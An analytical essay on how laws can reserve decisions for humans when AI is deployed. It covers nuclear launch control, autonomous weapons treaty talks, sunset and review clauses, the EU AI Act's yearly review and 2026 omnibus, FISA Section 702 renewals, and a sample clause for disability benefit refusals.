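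Writers on lock-in think early commitments matter more, which raises both the value of a good one and the harm of a bad one. They therefore do not simply recommend acting early or waiting. MacAskill also accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox: a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as rules that protect open debate, to prevent a far more complete lock-in of its values.

### Could a society fix only the power to take authority back?

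A middle position follows from the lock-in paradox. A constitution could bar public bodies from delegating a decision to AI unless people can take the decision back and carry on making it themselves. Everything else would stay open, including whether people or AI refuse disability claims. Kolt and colleagues similarly recommend fixing the overall goals while continuing to adjust the rules to new information.

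This requires much less of lawmakers than a list of decisions does. They need to know only that governments make mistakes and that officials lose skills they do not use, which people knew long before AI. They do not have to predict whether AI will be good at refusing claims or removing children. This approach also answers most of Jefferson's objection, since it gives later generations more control over what they inherit.

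The rule is hard to state precisely. A legal right to take a decision back from AI is of little use without a workable alternative, and the hospital committee had no safe way to run its service without AI. So the rule has to require a fallback, and somebody has to decide how good it must be. A benefits office could keep enough examiners to decide every claim within a month, or only enough to decide a tenth of them. The right number depends on how likely the office is to need them, so choosing it requires the kind of prediction the rule was supposed to avoid.

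It also matters which people can take decisions back from AI. A minister who can do so at will might use the power to help friends or punish opponents. A parliament might have the legal power but rely on AI for all its advice about whether to use it. Requiring a parliamentary vote and independent human advice would help with both problems, though no wording can ensure that representatives exercise their own judgment.

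The power to take authority back is permanent only if no later majority may give it up, but forbidding that would bind future generations to a decision made by the living, which is the lock-in paradox again. Still, forbidding people to surrender their future choices seems easier to justify than forbidding any particular choice. Many countries, for example, let a person take almost any job but will not enforce a contract of slavery.

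The rule would still have drawbacks. If AI became reliably better than examiners, the office would have to pay forever to keep humans ready to take over. The rule would also rule out some useful promises that work only because nobody can withdraw them. For example, two hostile countries might one day want an AI that both trust to enforce a peace treaty, but they would be forbidden to make the AI's authority final.

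The middle position therefore avoids about half of Collingridge's dilemma. It requires little early knowledge of AI, but control still weakens over time. Writing the rule into a constitution after the examiners have left would not bring them back.

Anyone who accepts the middle position has a strong reason to permanently reserve at least the decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans. Nobody can take back a launched nuclear missile, and a nuclear war could kill the people who were supposed to hold the power of revision.

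### The decision to use nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The Lima statement was not a treaty and included no means of checking whether either side kept to it.

States have since found it harder to agree on anything more formal. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on AI in the systems that command nuclear forces and carry their communications. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. According to the UN, the nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that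 every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

The United States, Britain and France promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but voted against a resolution that demanded human control and oversight of whole command and communications systems. A country could keep the narrower promise and still want AI to sort satellite warnings. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation also objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised control of a critical technology.

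Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It nevertheless suggests that agreement may be easier to reach on AI in the nuclear field than on other nuclear or AI questions. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas, likewise reports that a ban on AI in nuclear command appears to be gaining support.

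In 2019 the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI system able to order nuclear retaliation, because faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. Such a system might deter an enemy who hoped to win by striking first. But missile submarines already do this, since an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them all, and their crews can wait for an order.

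An automated nuclear launch system could act on a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was wrong. One good decision doesn't prove that humans are reliable, and another officer might have passed the warning on. But the gain from automating a launch is so small, and the possible loss so large, that even a tiny chance of error justifies a limit.

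Governments should permanently reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for humans, and they should do so now, while nobody has much to lose from it. No country is known to have given that decision to AI, and no armed force would have to rebuild anything to comply with a ban. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which could pass on the power to retaliate if the country's leaders were dead, left the launch to a small crew in a bunker, according to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009).

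It may already be late to limit AI's role in supplying the information behind a nuclear launch decision. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning, and could not check the raw satellite and radar data in that time. If AI selects and summarises the data, the president keeps formal authority but loses much of the real authority. A limit on who gives the order would not change this, so governments would also need to keep a separate warning channel that doesn't rely on the same AI, and give leaders more time by not planning to launch on warning alone.

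### Lethal force by autonomous weapons

In November 2026 the United States and China seemed to extend human control to other military decisions. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In his fuller wording, humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The limit on autonomy does not address a single drone attacking a single soldier. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

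In Geneva on 21 November, the day after Bessent spoke, the United States and Russia helped prevent negotiations on a binding treaty about this kind of weapon. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the end of a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block a decision.

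Before the conference, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year for two years. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted to move faster, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to work on an "instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss hosts called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

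Whether limits on autonomous weapons would come early or late depends on which decisions people delegate to the weapon. The UN describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and some quite old machines fit that description.

| What the machine decides | Example | Early or late? |
|---|---|---|
| When to fire at an incoming missile | The Phalanx gun, on American warships since 1980 | Very late, and few people object |
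| Which radar in an area to attack | Israel's Harpy drone, from around 1990 | Late |
| How to reach a target that a person chose, after jamming cuts the radio link | Drones in Ukraine | Late, because soldiers now depend on it |
| Which people to attack across a wide area | Scattered and disputed reports | Possibly still early |

The war in Ukraine has made a general ban on autonomous weapons much less likely. Jamming breaks the link between a drone and its operator, so an army that requires human control until the last second loses drones that its enemy would not. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. That tolerance is understandable, but other armies will cite it when they want the same weapons.

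The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear and take no revenge. If he is right, a permanent ban would lead to the deaths of civilians whom such weapons would have spared. His claim is plausible for some situations, such as identifying a tank in open country, but much less plausible for a crowded town, where a weapon has to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle. Autonomous weapons would also let a government attack people whom its own soldiers might refuse to shoot.

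The accountability argument is strongest for lethal targeting, because someone who has been killed cannot appeal. It supports requiring a human to decide that a particular person, or a particular group in a particular place, is a target. This limit is narrower than the one many campaigners want. A drone could still steer itself for the last few hundred metres, and a ship could still defend itself automatically. The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and regulate most of the others.

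Many countries support some kind of rule. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October, and campaigners counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Those countries could write their own treaty without the United States and Russia, as governments did with landmines in 1997.

But the landmine treaty also shows that such a limit is unlikely to be permanent. For over twenty-five years it looked like one of the great successes of arms control, although the largest military powers never joined. In 2025, with neighbouring Russia at war, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all began withdrawing, which the treaty allows on only six months' notice.

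## How can a limit be revised without being worn away?

The countries leaving the landmine treaty had to announce it. A limit on AI can weaken without any announcement when lawmakers keep postponing it or adding exceptions, or when the office stops replacing its examiners. A limit that nobody could change would prevent some of this weakening but make any mistakes in it permanent. Lawmakers can instead write into the law how and when they will change the limit.

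### Five devices and the errors they guard against

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Suppose a 2027 law allows only humans to refuse disability claims and expires in 2032. In 2031, officials gather evidence and a committee holds hearings, then lawmakers renew the limit, change it or let it lapse. This helps prevent a needless limit from surviving just because nobody repeals it. But opponents of a good limit can end it just by delaying the vote past the expiry date.

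A review clause requires somebody to re-examine a rule by a set date but leaves it in force meanwhile. *Review clauses in EU legislation* (2024), a study by the European Parliamentary Research Service, describes such clauses as common practice in EU law. They guard against neglect without putting the limit at risk. Their weakness is that lawmakers can ignore any change the reviewer recommends.

Lawmakers can also state in advance what evidence would loosen the limit, such as a finding that an AI wrongly refuses no more people than examiners do. Suppliers then can't get the limit loosened by lobbying alone, and supporters of the limit can't keep raising the standard once the AI has met it. But lawmakers have to choose the right measure years ahead, and the limit must allow people to collect the evidence.

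A staged trial is one way to collect evidence on whether to revise the limit. The AI first decides claims without its decisions taking effect, then makes real refusals in one district, then in several. The office stops the trial if the results at any stage are poor. This guards against a large mistake all at once.

Trials tend to continue even when their results are mixed, though. In 2023 France authorised a trial, until March 2025, of AI that monitors security camera footage for suspicious events, mainly for the 2024 Olympics. An evaluation committee found that the software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but bad at spotting abandoned bags. Lawmakers still voted to extend the trial to 2027 as part of a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with that bill, and the government then put it into a bill for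 the 2030 Winter Olympics. The original law had not specified how well the software had to perform, so mixed results could not end the trial.

The fifth device makes it easier to add a decision to the reserved list than to remove one. A minister might add a decision by order, while removing it would take a vote in parliament. This guards against small exceptions that each look harmless but together wear the limit away. It suits decisions that would be harder to take back from AI than to hand over later. For other decisions, it risks a list that only grows, since a minister who fears a scandal has reason to add to it. Parliament could reduce that risk by making the minister's additions lapse after two years unless it confirms them.

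### What happens if nobody acts?

Legislatures often fail to pass bills that most of their members want. They run out of time, or a dispute about something else holds up a bill. So it matters a great deal what happens by law if they do nothing.

| What the law puts an end date on | If lawmakers do nothing | Who has to win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | The office may let AI refuse claims | People who want to keep the limit |
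| The permission to use AI | Examiners make all refusals again | People who want to keep the AI |
| Neither, but a review is due | The current rule stays | People who want a change |

Even a popular limit can lapse under the first arrangement. If it comes up for renewal every two years and has a 90% chance of passing each time, its chance of surviving ten renewals is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The second arrangement is usually better for benefit refusals, provided the office still has its examiners. If lawmakers deadlock, claimants go back to a system everybody already understands. If the examiners have gone, letting the permission lapse creates a backlog, so lawmakers will renew it regardless of the evidence. An expiry date on a delegation is therefore credible only while the office could manage without the AI.

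Putting the end date on the permission also has a drawback, because a deadlock over renewal would take the AI away from claimants even if it was better than the examiners.

### Do expiry dates make lawmakers think again?

Legal scholars have made a good theoretical case for temporary laws. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that they suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can act on what little they know and then decide again when they know more. An expiry date also means that supporters must organise to renew the law, whereas opponents would otherwise have to organise to repeal it.

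Yair Listokin went further in *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008). He argued that when policies are easy to reverse, lawmakers should sometimes prefer one with uncertain results, even if it looks worse on average. Suppose a familiar policy is worth 5 a year, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Over ten years the familiar policy yields 50. Lawmakers who try the new one for a year, then keep whichever is better, can expect 62.5. This result depends on their dropping the new policy if it fails, which legislatures find hard.

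Sofia Ranchordás, who compared several countries in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also favours these devices. But she warns that politicians often use an expiry date to get a controversial bill passed, then renew the law without seriously evaluating it.

American states tried expiry dates on a large scale. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which state agencies would close unless lawmakers renewed them. About 35 states followed within a few years. The reviews took a lot of staff time and led to few important agencies closing, and by 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its system and has abolished dozens of agencies. But in 2019 its legislature failed to agree on a bill to renew the state plumbing board, and the governor kept the board open using emergency powers he still held after a hurricane.

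Surveillance law is a harder test, because the government badly wants to keep the powers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It several times renewed the power used for the mass collection of Americans' phone records, before ending the mass collection in 2015. The expiry date that year gave reformers a chance to change the law, but they could make their case only because Edward Snowden had leaked details of the programme in 2013. At earlier renewals, most of the public did not know what Congress was renewing.

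Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had the most renewals lately. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, and the agencies also pick up messages that Americans send them. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches the collection for Americans' messages. In 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote.

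At the next deadline, in April 2026, House leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, and Congress extended the power only to the end of the month (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). In *Keep Pushing* (2026), written for the EFF, Guariglia welcomed the extra days as a chance to win the warrant rule. The House then passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms. According to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), these were tougher criminal penalties for abuse and a requirement that the FBI explain in writing its searches for information about Americans. The Senate did not agree, and Congress extended the power for another six weeks.

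By June the argument had largely moved to other subjects. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes how Democrats refused to renew the power because of President Trump's choice to oversee the intelligence agencies temporarily, while Trump refused to approve a renewal without an unrelated election bill. The power lapsed on 12 June.

Very little then happened, because a special court had approved the collection for a year in March and the agencies carried on under that approval. The Speaker of the House had once warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the power, but by July Roll Call found that Congress was in no hurry to restore it. In November the intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the power. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to put the renewal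 into the annual defence bill before the arrival of a new Congress that was more likely to demand reforms. In early December *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described the outcome as open.

The expiry dates made Congress debate warrants every few years, which it would hardly have done under a permanent law. But evidence about the programme did not decide the result in June. A lapse also has little effect if earlier approvals remain in force. A law that allows AI to refuse claims until 2030 should therefore end every approval granted under it on the day the law expires.

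### The European Union's yearly review

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two lists that the EU has to keep up to date. The first bans certain uses. The second, in Annex III, names "high-risk" uses that are allowed under conditions such as testing and human oversight. It includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. An office that meets the conditions may still let the AI decide, though data protection law may prevent this, so Annex III is not a reserved list. But both lists raise the same problem as a reserved list, which is how to revise a limit as the technology changes.

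Changing the list of bans takes a new EU law, but the Commission can change the high-risk list on its own. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period to six. To add a use, the Commission must find that the use falls within one of eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

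The Commission's power to change the list lasts five years at a time. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that power renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object.

Under the act's review clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess both lists once a year. It reviews the eight areas every four years from 2028 and the whole act every four years from 2029.

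The European Commission published the first yearly assessment, its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May. The Commission had asked governments for their views, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that the OECD compiles largely from news reports. Almost half fell outside the act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved a closer look.

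Most governments saw no need to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses, and thought it too early to judge. They had a point, because the bans had applied only since February 2025, national authorities could not yet enforce them, and the high-risk rules had not begun to apply. The Commission found one likely gap, AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. It chose to monitor several other matters, including chatbots that offer mental health support and complaints that the high-risk list did not mention social welfare clearly enough.

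The Commission counted people who skipped the question about changing a list as satisfied with it. This makes the lists look more popular than the evidence shows, especially as respondents who did comment often wanted additions. The incidents it covered ended in May 2025, so that evidence was almost a year old when the report appeared. The report says a fuller assessment of the bans would be possible once they had applied for at least a year, but they had already applied for fifteen months by publication.

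### Was the 2026 omnibus learning or erosion?

While this review was under way, the EU was changing the act by another route. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" on AI, separate from the one that would amend the GDPR. The AI omnibus became law in July 2026, a week before the main high-risk rules were due to start. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, sixteen months late, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and toys, a year late. Since 2 December 2026 the omnibus has also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

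The EU's stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply with the act were late, as were many of the national authorities. Companies would have had to spend money meeting requirements that had not been fully explained. On this view, lawmakers learned about the burden of the rules and changed the date, but left the requirements largely alone. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, likewise finds that the act's structure and its approach to risk remain intact.

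The ban is the better evidence of learning, because lawmakers saw a harm their original list had missed and added it within two years. The yearly review can't have contributed much, however, because Parliament and the governments agreed on the ban thirteen days before the Commission published its report. Public anger probably mattered more, after users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026.

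There are also good reasons to call the delay erosion. Nobody had learned whether the high-risk rules worked, since they had never applied. The EU's institutions and the standards bodies had caused much of the earlier delay that they then used to justify this one. Most of the smaller changes loosened the act. For example, companies once had to *ensure* that staff understood the AI they used, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. More than 100 civil society groups had already called the Commission's wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

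The delay also has a lasting effect. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, so a later start exempts more systems. A health insurer that begins using an AI to set premiums in November 2027 may never have to meet the rules if the design stays the same. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but by then a benefits office could have let its examiners go.

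Some critics wanted larger changes. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gave itself more time. If she is right about the burden, companies will be no happier in December 2027 and will ask for another delay.

One way to tell learning from erosion is to ask what lawmakers found out. Loosening a rule is learning if they found that a use was less dangerous than they had feared. If they found only that the people bound by the rule were not ready, the rule may have been sound, and those people may give the same excuse at the next deadline. By this test, the ban counts as learning and the delay mostly as erosion, though the erosion is probably mild if the new dates hold.

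The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and in any case no later than December 2027 for Annex III. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. A fixed date lets companies plan, and it stops the people who write the standards from controlling when the rules start, but the rules will take effect even if the standards aren't ready.

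### Limits in American state law

Illinois has already acted on one matter that the European Commission left for monitoring. In August 2025 it passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans, provided they review and approve the plans. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

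An ordinary statute can reserve a decision without setting an expiry date or a scheduled review. The limit stays in force if the legislature does nothing, but the legislature could repeal it as easily as it passed it. That is a reasonable compromise for an early limit.

The evidence is harder to get. In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Users reported a larger fall in depression symptoms than people on a waiting list. This suggests that the limit could one day harm people who cannot get a therapist, although one trial in which staff watched the conversations doesn't show that AI therapy is safe without supervision. The Illinois act lists no exception for trials, so lawmakers there may have to rely on results from other states, such as Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots through disclosure and privacy rules.

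The Illinois act also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Suppliers could respond by calling the same chatbot a wellness coach, much as organisations avoided the GDPR's rule on automated decisions by adding a person to the process.

Utah has tried an expiry date as well. Its 2024 law on telling consumers when they are dealing with generative AI was due to lapse in May 2025. Lawmakers extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the duty to disclose, mostly to cases where a consumer asks or the conversation is sensitive. They did reconsider the law, but after only a year they can't have had much evidence about its effects. Colorado postponed its broader 2024 law on high-risk AI before it took effect, as the EU did a year later. Legislatures evidently find it easier to pass a demanding rule with a distant start date than to let the rule take effect on time.

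### Can reviews keep up with AI?

If a developer releases a new version every four months, a five-year review cycle spans 15 versions and a yearly one spans three. The evidence in the EU's first yearly review was about three versions old when the Commission published it. Shorter cycles would have limited benefit, because collecting evidence, consulting people and writing a report take most of a year.

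Lawmakers can move faster when they have to. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the AI omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. A companion bill that would change the GDPR was proposed on the same day and is still unfinished. The obvious difference is that only the AI bill had a deadline, which fell in August.

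A law can also require a review when a specified event occurs, rather than on a set date. The EU already uses triggers of this kind. The AI Act places extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a rough sign of capability. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on a platform once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

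For benefit refusals, a capability trigger might require a review when a new AI makes fewer errors than examiners on the office's own test. The review would alert lawmakers that their limit may have become unnecessary. However, the test cases have to resemble real claims, and suppliers must not see them beforehand.

A trigger based on use guards against the opposite mistake. Lawmakers could require the office to report to parliament when examiners overturn fewer than 2% of the AI's recommendations, or when it has too few examiners to manage without the AI. These figures are easy to count. But heavy use is a sign that the AI has become difficult to withdraw, so lawmakers would have to set the threshold to trigger a report while they can still act on it.

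The right interval between reviews depends on what is being reviewed. Error rates can change with every new version, so the office should test each version before using it to decide anything. Staffing changes over a year or two. People's views about whether they are owed a human decision probably change over a decade, and asking parliament to reopen that question every year would waste its time and give lobbyists a yearly chance to influence the answer. A fixed review date is still useful in case officials fail to notice or report an event that should trigger a review.

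### A sample clause for benefit refusals

A law could combine these devices as follows. The figures are illustrative and assume an office that refuses 10,000 disability claims a year.

1. Only an examiner who has read the file may refuse, reduce or end a disability benefit. AI may gather evidence, recommend a decision or grant a benefit. If the AI has not granted a claim within 30 days, it goes to an examiner.
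2. For one year, the office runs the AI silently on every claim, without showing examiners its decisions.
3. Independent reviewers then recheck 3,000 refusals by the AI and 3,000 by examiners, without knowing who made them. The AI passes if the reviewers can be 95% confident that its share of wrong refusals is less than two percentage points above the examiners' share. It must also refuse no more claims in total than the examiners did on the same files, and do no worse on any common type of disability.
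4. If the AI passes, parliament may vote to let it make up to 5% of refusals for two years. Anyone it refuses can have an examiner decide the claim afresh, and receives a basic payment in the meantime.
5. A new version of the AI must pass the test in paragraph 3 before it refuses anyone.
6. The office keeps enough examiners to decide every claim within 60 days without AI. It proves this by switching the AI off for one week a year. Parliament may not raise the 5% share while the office is failing this test.
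7. The minister may suspend the AI at any time. Only parliament may extend the trial or raise the share.
8. If parliament does not vote to extend the trial, it ends after two years, together with every approval given under it. Examiners take over all unfinished claims. Paragraph 1 stays in force.
9. Every two years the national auditor publishes how many people examiners wrongly refused and how many of them the AI would have paid. Parliament must then hold a vote on whether to keep paragraph 1. If it fails to do so, the paragraph stays.

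The first paragraph covers reducing and ending benefits because otherwise an office could let the AI grant a claim and cancel it a month later. The 30-day rule prevents an office from effectively refusing a claim by delaying it.

The margin determines how many files the test needs. Suppose examiners are wrong in 10% of refusals. With a two-point margin and 6,000 files, an AI that is also wrong in 10% has about an 83% chance of passing, while one that is wrong in 12% has a 5% chance. Rechecking 6,000 files at four hours each would occupy about 15 people for a year, which a national office can afford. A one-point margin would be fairer to claimants but would need about four times as many files. With the two-point margin, the AI would make only 500 refusals a year during the trial, so one that only just deserved to fail would wrongly refuse ten more people a year than examiners would.

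The limit on total refusals is there because the number of people wrongly refused can rise even when the percentage of refusals that are wrong stays the same. If 10% of refusals are wrong, examiners who refuse 10,000 people wrong 1,000 of them, while an AI that refuses 15,000 wrongs 1,500.

Retesting every version would be expensive if the reviewers had to start again each time. They could instead keep the rechecked files secret from suppliers and run each new version on them. They would then only have to judge refusals that no earlier decision-maker had made. They would need to replace the files regularly as medical practice and benefit rules changed.

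Paragraph 9 is the only protection against a limit that is no longer justified. It forces parliament to consider a harm that would otherwise go unnoticed, though members could still vote to keep the limit without reading the figures. An ordinary law also cannot stop a later parliament from extending the trial through an unrelated bill, as French lawmakers did with the camera trial.

People who think a disabled person is owed a human decision would remove the route to a trial. They should still want the auditor's figures, which would show how many people go without money because of that principle.
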